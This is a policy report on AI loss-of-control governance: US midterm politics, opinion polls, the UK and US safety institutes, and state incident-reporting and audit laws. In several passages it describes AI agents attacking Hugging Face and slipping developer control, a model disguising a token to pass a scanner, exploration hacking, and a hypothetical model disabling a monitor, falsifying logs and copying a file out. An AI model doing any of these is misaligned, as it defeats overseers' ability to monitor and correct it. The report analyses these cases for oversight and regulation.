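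Coxon lost equity, which suggests that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. The evidence from the Hugging Face attack doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because the attack happened and the victim reported it first. It shows that a leading developer lost control of its agents for several days. It doesn't show whether a more capable system could escape control permanently, and it is only weak evidence of a risk of human extinction, because the agents seemed to be looking for information about a test.

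### The midterms and the position in December

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. AI probably did not decide many of these votes. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) says that this was not "the AI election", except in some local races and ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. These measures concerned land, power and local planning more than superintelligence.

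The result still matters because the majority party controls committees, hearings and subpoenas. House Democratic committee leaders had already asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours of finding them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and on the morning after the election Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override it, or 67 senators if all vote, so 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans.

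Hashim expects a strong law in the first months of 2027 anyway, because the defeat may weaken Trump's hold on his party and make him more willing to sign. According to the National Law Review analysis, gridlock is a real possibility because Democrats themselves disagree about licensing and liability. Hashim's forecast seems too confident, since it depends on Trump accepting binding rules that his administration has opposed.

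AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no consensus among members of Congress on what a final bill should contain, whether federal rules should override state laws, or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. That week, Sanders said the government should treat AI as a national emergency, and a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development.

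### Other governments

The UK, the EU, China, Australia and Canada all signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, though they later took different approaches. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and mentioned problems with controlling them.

The EU went furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 lists unintended control problems relating to "alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models, and its duties for developers of the most capable models began to apply in August 2025. In September 2026, von der Leyen announced talks with leading laboratories, as well as international work on model testing and early warning of dangers, according to IrtaFax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

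The UK government promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September 2026 that cooperation on AI would be central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

A Chinese standards committee warned in its AI safety framework of September 2024 that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. This description of loss of control was more vivid than those most Western governments have given. The framework was industry guidance with no legal force, but it is evidence that Chinese officials do not ignore the problem.

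Australia and Canada came close to adopting binding AI rules but did not. In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, one of which would have required human control or intervention, but its national plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The bill was mostly about discrimination and harm from systems already in use, so its failure is weak evidence of how Canadian legislators regard AGI.

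### What the polls measure

Most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly even before the attack on Hugging Face. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* is based on a survey from February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports almost the same result from an AP-NORC poll in September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no significant change between spring and early summer in views on whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. The events of the summer and September therefore seem to have changed politicians' behaviour more than the public's general view of AI.

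Poll results on extinction are less steady. In 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Concern was slightly lower when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, and lower still in a late 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs. It rose again after March 2025, according to YouGov. Other pollsters use different wording. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports how many voters thought extinction likely, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll that asked respondents to choose among several levels of risk.

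| Source | Date and sample | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Spring 2023, 20,810 adults | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
| YouGov | November 2023, 1,989 adults | Same question | 43% very or somewhat |
| MarketingProfs | November–December 2024, 1,110 adults | Same question | 36% very or somewhat |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly |
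| Jain | May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little |
| The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
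| Los Angeles Times | September 2026, US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |

The majority of Americans who fear for humanity in the Politico poll includes people who chose "moderate" risk; without them, it is not a majority. In Jain's poll, 27 per cent thought extinction likely, and only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. People who think extinction likely may not hold the belief firmly, or may see nothing they can do about the risk. Either way, their belief gives politicians little reason to expect voters to punish inaction.

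Support for slowing down also depends on the alternatives offered. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent of Americans wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in the same week that very few wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In December 2025, eight in ten of the 1,001 voters surveyed for Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* had chosen careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. People apparently want AI that is both developed carefully and ahead of China's, and most polls don't make them choose between the two.

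Opinion abroad is similar. IrtaFax reports that Politico's pollster found between 45 and 51 per cent of people in the UK, Germany, Spain, France, Canada and the United States favoured a pause. In an Opinium poll for LBC, 37 per cent of British adults wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18 per cent wanted to stop their development altogether.

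American liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives had this worry, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. This partisan divide could make legislation harder to pass even as total concern rises, because a Senate bill still needs Republican votes.

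### Why attention grew when it did

Gains in AI capability are the underlying cause of government concern, since nobody would worry about losing control of systems that could do very little. But these gains can't explain the timing by themselves, because capability rose throughout 2024 and 2025 while the US government was cutting back its safety rules. Politicians seem to respond to events that make a gain visible, such as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos.

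The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation probably influenced politicians in different ways. Several proposals followed the attack before Coxon said anything, and members kept citing it in bills and letters. It gave them a specific failure to legislate against. But the rush of dozens of members came only after Coxon's post, nearly two months after the attack. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the Hindustan Times, said most politicians were hearing directly from a researcher for the first time. Without the attack, an insider's warning might have faded as the extinction statement did after 2023, when there was no comparable incident to point to.

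The influence of advocacy is harder to assess. Campaigners had spent years preparing arguments and building contacts in Congress, which may explain why members had proposals ready within days. This effort was organised, as critics say, but organised campaigns are normal in politics, and opponents of regulation were spending tens of millions of dollars on their own.

Rivalry with China has increased both the pressure to build AGI quickly and concern about its risks. It gave the 2024 commission a reason to want AGI quickly and Johnson a reason to oppose a moratorium, but it also led to the 2025 hearing at which members asked whether any country could control superintelligence. Legislators whose only worry is that the United States might lose the race will resist anything that slows it down, while those who think China could lose control of its own systems have a reason to want rules that bind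 both countries.

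## Government institutes and public funding for alignment research

Several governments have set up technical institutes to examine advanced AI themselves. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada have their own.

Ministries can write policy, but they rarely employ people who can train a model or break its safeguards. AI companies employ many such people, but they won't show competitors their unreleased models and have little commercial reason to fund research that may never improve a product. A government institute can hire specialists, such as AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate paper at OpenAI. Because the institute sells nothing, rival companies can all let it test their models before release. It can also fund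 mathematics that may take years to prove useful.

### From safety to security

The taskforce that Ian Hogarth led from June 2023 became the UK's AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or free speech. Loss of control stayed in its remit, and its alignment work continued after the name change. In an April talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described the institute's alignment team as new.

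The American institute changed more. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into CAISI. In its announcement, which appears in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries.

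The centre got its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies in late September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order defines the new term as the technologies that federal law already calls AI. American officials therefore now describe ordinary AI with a term that researchers reserve for systems well beyond human ability.

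| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Original name, November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
| Main risks it tests for | Severe harms, including loss of control | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, flaws in foreign systems |
| Alignment research | Its own team and a fund for outside work | Not among its listed tasks |
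| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |

The American budget is about an eighth of the British one, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The American centre has also struggled to keep a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

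### How AISI divides up the alignment problem

UK AISI's alignment team studies AI systems that could cause very serious harm by acting on their own, outside human control. In its May 2025 research agenda, AISI stated that no known technical safeguard is reliable past AGI. It thinks researchers tend to pick elegant or easily tested problems, leaving other necessary work undone.

The team therefore works backwards from a sketch of the safety case that a developer would need. It lists the claims that have to be true and looks for those that nobody can yet support. It then restates each gap as a problem in an established field, such as game theory or complexity theory, and funds specialists in that field to work on it. They don't need to have studied alignment, and many can work at once because most of the problems don't depend on each other. The team estimates that the problems already on the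 list are enough for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

The first sketches are about honesty. An honest system could tell people whether a plan is likely to cause harm, and could help with other alignment research without sabotaging it. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general. The team hopes to support these sketches with asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some property given enough good data, training time and network capacity. This is a compromise between testing current models, which may reveal little about later ones, and proving that a particular model is safe on every input, which is probably too hard.

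Even a successful proof would usually allow a small error rate, which may be tolerable if the errors are random. But a capable model that could choose where to fail might make its errors on the few answers that matter most, such as a review of the code that monitors it.

#### One claim, followed down

One claim in the institute's debate safety case is that training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play. Exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately stops improving, is a major obstacle to supporting this claim. The team has divided the task of finding a way to detect it into separate problems for three groups of researchers.

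Mathematicians can prove that training gets close to the best result when the error landscape is convex, like a bowl with one lowest point. The landscapes of neural networks have many dips, so these proofs don't apply. Pfau suggests using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with such landscapes. Its specialists could look for a principled way to make small changes to a trained model's weights. If performance stayed stable under those changes, that would be evidence that the model had not been performing below its ability.

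People who study the inside of models get a different problem, which the team calls eliciting bad contexts. A model may do well on every training question and still behave badly on a similar one. Finding such questions probably means searching with access to the model's internal workings, which is hard but much narrower than explaining the entire network. People designing debate protocols can assume that somebody else will solve this problem and work on their own part.

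Researchers can deliberately train small models to hack exploration, then test which methods detect this. They can also sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best one to estimate how much reward further exploration might bring. If the best of 100 answers received a much higher reward than the trained model's usual answer, the trained model probably missed or avoided better answers.

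Pfau said in 2025 that the mathematical results were still a long way off. The method also works only if its gaps can be stated precisely. One reader of the agenda objected that some gaps, such as human judges' consistent mistakes, could grow to include the whole alignment problem. A team member replied by proposing to assume that judges are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions. A protocol would check whether mistakes on that fraction could reverse the result and, if so, report that it was uncertain. This is a weaker assumption than that judges are unbiased, but the team admits it is still a big one.

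### The Alignment Project

AISI pays for outside work mainly through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. The first backers included its Canadian counterpart, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and some could also get computing power. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and that the fund had reached £27 million and made 60 grants in eight countries. The fund is more than three times the American centre's annual budget.

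OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Developers are therefore helping to pay for research that may later show their methods don't work. This is to their credit, but the people running a fund that needs their money may hesitate to offend them. Having AISI run the fund provides some protection against this.

It is too early to judge the project by its results, since theoretical work of this kind often takes more than a year. The institute's own team has produced more so far. It published the debate safety case, and in 2026 Bowkis and colleagues examined whether people can safely hand alignment research over to AI, a topic the agenda had left for later.

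### What companies let the institutes see

An evaluator with access only to the finished product can miss serious mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test may confirm that an agent booked the right flight but overlook a serious mistake it made along the way. Finding that mistake requires a record of every step. Research on a model's reasoning or internal activity requires even more access, which only the developer can give.

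Google DeepMind has let AISI test its most capable models since November 2023, and in December 2025 the two signed a memorandum that extended their partnership to research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that the company will share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI, and that the two will publish joint reports. The joint research will cover three subjects: monitoring models' written reasoning, AI that harms people's wellbeing while following their instructions, and the effects of AI on the economy. Only the first is close to scalable oversight. The announcement does not specify how deeply AISI's staff can inspect a model, or whether the company can stop them from publishing their findings.

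The American centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release and some research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These build on earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the centre renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions. All its agreements with developers are voluntary. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre may conduct only unclassified evaluations and must focus on "demonstrable risks", with cyber, biological and chemical weapons as examples. The examples do not include loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate on present systems because it is expected mainly from future ones. The centre must also oppose burdensome foreign regulation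 of American technology, according to the same page, and this duty could conflict with reporting that American technology is unsafe.

### Washington's review and the Super Intelligence Force

The security review that the Trump administration introduced in August 2026 is also voluntary. Developers can submit advanced models before release, but they do not have to wait for the result. The Straits Times reported that people in the industry doubted the review would have much force, given the administration's preference for light regulation. It could still be useful if officials find flaws that a company wants to fix, but it offers little protection if the company disagrees with them or is in a hurry.

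On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

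The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. If the count began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says that under its charter the Force must also review how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and suggest improvements that need no new legal powers. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would also consider what Congress might do, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Trump has not said that the Force can inspect a model, order a test or delay a release.

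So far it looks like a committee that will write a report, though it could still matter because its members run agencies with real powers and have direct access to the president. But none of them is known as an AI researcher, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told Associated Press that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge presents AI safety as a national security question for the executive to settle in secret.

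### Shared research priorities

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is one of two international documents meant to give all these bodies a common picture. It came out of the Bletchley Park summit, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Experts from about 30 countries summarise the evidence on what AI can do and how well safeguards work, but don't recommend policies.

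*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) turns this kind of evidence into a list of research to do next. It drew on a meeting in Singapore in May and on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. No contributor is listed from the American centre, although Elham Tabassi, its former chief technology officer, took part while at the Brookings Institution.

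The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The new edition adds a fourth part, on preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. On loss of control, it recommends developing tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check oversight that developers have handed to AI. Developers already use AI to supervise AI internally, and Casper and Mindermann warn that people may struggle to understand the resulting system.

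Competitors can agree on such a list because a better test for a hidden goal gives its inventor little commercial advantage. The agreement commits them to little, though, because the contributors spoke only for themselves and neither document funds the research or obliges anyone to do it. Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that developers sometimes need a reason to use existing safeguards more than they need new ones.

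### Depending on goodwill

Critics usually object that the institutes see only what companies choose to show them. Neither the British nor the American institute can force a developer to hand over a model, so an institute that embarrassed a company might lose access to its next model.

They have nevertheless found serious faults. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Combined with another trick, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within a day. In a December 2025 report on trends, AISI said it had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. For one kind of biological misuse, however, this took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. AISI's tests also supplied some of the more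 worrying evidence about how much GPT-6 Astra can do without written reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues criticised a research plan that OpenAI and Anthropic have both pursued.

These examples show that the institutes don't simply approve what they are given. But most of the examples also served the developers' interests, since a company usually wants to know about a security hole before attackers find it. Goodwill would be harder to maintain if an institute concluded that a model was misaligned and that its release, worth billions of dollars, should be delayed.

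An institute needs nobody's permission to test models that anyone can download. In 2026 the American centre published assessments of two such Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely some systems performed. NIST has since issued guidance under the CAISI name on handling incidents during training and testing, so the centre has not stopped publishing entirely.

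The centre's independence from the government now looks at least as doubtful as its independence from companies. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or withhold findings that the industry dislikes. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

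## Audits and disclosure duties

Legislators can compel developers to act, whereas the British and American institutes depend on companies' goodwill. Legislators have mostly relied on four duties: a developer may have to publish its safety framework, report serious incidents, let an independent auditor check its work, or obey a regulator's order. A company could meet the first three and still train a model it cannot supervise.

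### Which developers the laws cover

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach the SB 53 threshold in about 29 days.

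New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states use the same basic template. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with no product yet, such as Safe Superintelligence, could therefore train a very large model without having to publish a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't.

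| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
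| Outside checks | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions | No audit required | No audit required | Annual audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $600 million, 600 times California's. American legislators had considered much larger fines. A California Legislature bill analysis shows that late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. The original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final state fines are too small to worry a company of that size, so the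 laws probably depend more on the threat of bad publicity.

### Publishing a framework

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

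The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, responds if it is, and uses outside assessors. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it. This requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring work on scalable oversight.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, a detailed set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

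OpenAI describes three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model can deceive people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to. A Tier 2 model does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably escape detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is evading human control.

An outsider who reads this learns that OpenAI treats the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitors as a warning sign, and can ask which tier GPT-6 Astra has reached. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and defines them with descriptions of abilities, not test scores. A model that could evade its monitors but never tries would be in the same tier as one that evades them whenever it can, and this is the distinction an alignment team most needs to make.

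California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, and OpenAI has named its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that counts under the state's law, SB 53. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. Breaking a stricter promise in the older framework would probably not in itself violate SB 53, though a misleading statement about it could.

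A company can also weaken its framework. SB 53 requires the company to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but the state does not have to approve the change. A developer could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and comply with this rule by publishing the change on time and explaining why it was made.

Some of the most useful evidence stays confidential. Every three months, large developers normally have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules late in the bill's passage. This makes alignment programmes harder for outsiders to judge, because a model that writes a company's code or helps train its successor could do harm before any customer uses it.

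### Reporting an incident

A framework describes what should happen, while an incident report can show that a safeguard failed. The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, causing death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
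- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the last of these is likely to tell the authorities about an alignment failure before anyone gets hurt.

#### An incident in internal testing

Suppose a large developer that operates in all three states is testing an unreleased model's programming ability. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that the model switched off a monitor, falsified the logs to hide this from them and copied a file to an outside computer. Nobody is hurt. The test was not designed to provoke deception, and the company concludes that the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company must then make these reports.

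| Who must be told | Under which law | By when |
|---|---|---|
| A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the state's attorney general | SB 315 | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | 16 March |
| The European Commission's AI Office | AI Act and code of practice | Unclear for an unreleased model |
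| The police or another suitable authority | All three state laws | Within 24 hours, but only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European duty is unclear because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, while the code expects signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life. If the code applied and the file contained the model's own weights, the code would treat the incident as a serious cybersecurity breach and give the signatory five days to report it. The code is stricter on this point than the state laws, which count the theft of weights only if it causes death or injury.

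The company would not have to tell the public. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and plan to publish yearly summaries that leave out the companies' names. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

#### What would go unreported

In this example, no state would require a report if the test had been meant to find out whether the model would deceive its monitors, however alarming the result. States might also not require one if the model had hacked another company without hiding anything from its developer, because their laws cover a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

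The attack on Hugging Face may fall into this gap. Nobody was hurt, and it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense SB 53 requires. In the other OpenAI case, a model disguised a password-like token to get past a scanner but openly explained what it was doing. House Democratic leaders have asked developers to report misalignment as well as safety incidents, which would probably cover both cases, but their request is not legally binding.

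Every deadline also depends on the company noticing the problem. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A developer that monitors its agents badly will find and report fewer incidents, so it may look safer than a more careful competitor.

Employees can fill part of this gap. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It does not similarly protect someone who tells an outside research group such as METR. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's final law dropped whistleblower protections altogether.

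### Independent audits

Companies write their own frameworks and incident reports. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require a yearly outside check of them, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that the enacted law also sets the 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines.

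The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text from before final passage, requires the auditor to employ or hire people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer has to publish, though the developer may forbid taking notes or require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

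The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and whether senior staff had enough power to enforce them. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The copy that state officials receive may also have redactions.

Such an audit could reveal much about how a company runs its alignment programme. If the framework commits the company to an alignment assessment before staff start using a new model, the auditor can check whether it happened in time and whether anyone acted on a bad result. If the company promises to keep graders away from a model's written reasoning, the auditor can look for runs where graders had access to it.

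The audit checks compliance with the law, which mostly means compliance with a framework that the company wrote. If the framework calls for three alignment tests, the auditor can confirm that staff ran all three, but does not have to ask whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. A company with a vague framework also has fewer specific commitments that it could fail to meet.

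#### Finding enough auditors

California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Illinois will require audits from 2028 and may struggle to find enough auditors, because few organisations employ people who understand frontier models and have no financial ties to the companies that build them.

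California has since passed two laws to address the shortage. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813, which covers independent verification organisations, on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how these organisations can assess AI systems, and that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Both laws will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, since most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

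State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said it showed that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The two laws appear to organise a supply of auditors without requiring developers to hire one. This is useful preparation, but until audits are mandatory, the developers with the most to hide can decline them.

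The White House Accord also relies on auditors. Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. AP reports that it is voluntary, provides for both internal and external auditors to assess safety, and leaves room for later regulation. If the companies keep to it, outside audits could begin before Illinois requires them. A company that broke its promise to the president would not be breaking the law.

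### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit mostly examines decisions a company has already made, whereas an embedded evaluator works alongside staff and may see a problem while the company can still change its plans. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would accept such evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the more detailed of the two. According to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, METR's staff get "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except for certain categories, such as model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking.

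That is a reasonable commercial concern, but without those details METR would find it much harder to confirm that a new design keeps the model's reasoning readable.

OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. OpenAI staff had disagreed over METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while the safety researcher Tomek Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

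When a company redacts an evaluator's findings, readers cannot tell whether it removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. The state laws deal with this better, because a company that redacts the documents they require must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The Illinois audit will have to check whether OpenAI follows its own commitments, which none of the four assessments the company arranged in November was designed to do.

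Embedded evaluators can talk to researchers every day, so they may hear about a failed experiment or a disagreement that never reaches a final report. An auditor under the Illinois law may never have that advantage. But the company sets the limits of an embedded evaluator's arrangement and can end it. An Illinois auditor also depends on the company for payment, but the law requires the company to have an auditor.

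### Orders from a regulator

A company that has published a framework, reported an incident and passed an audit can still release its model unless a regulator orders it not to. The order itself reveals nothing about the company's alignment programme, but a regulator with the power to issue one can usually demand evidence first.

The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. None of the American state laws gives officials a comparable right to test a model against its developer's wishes.

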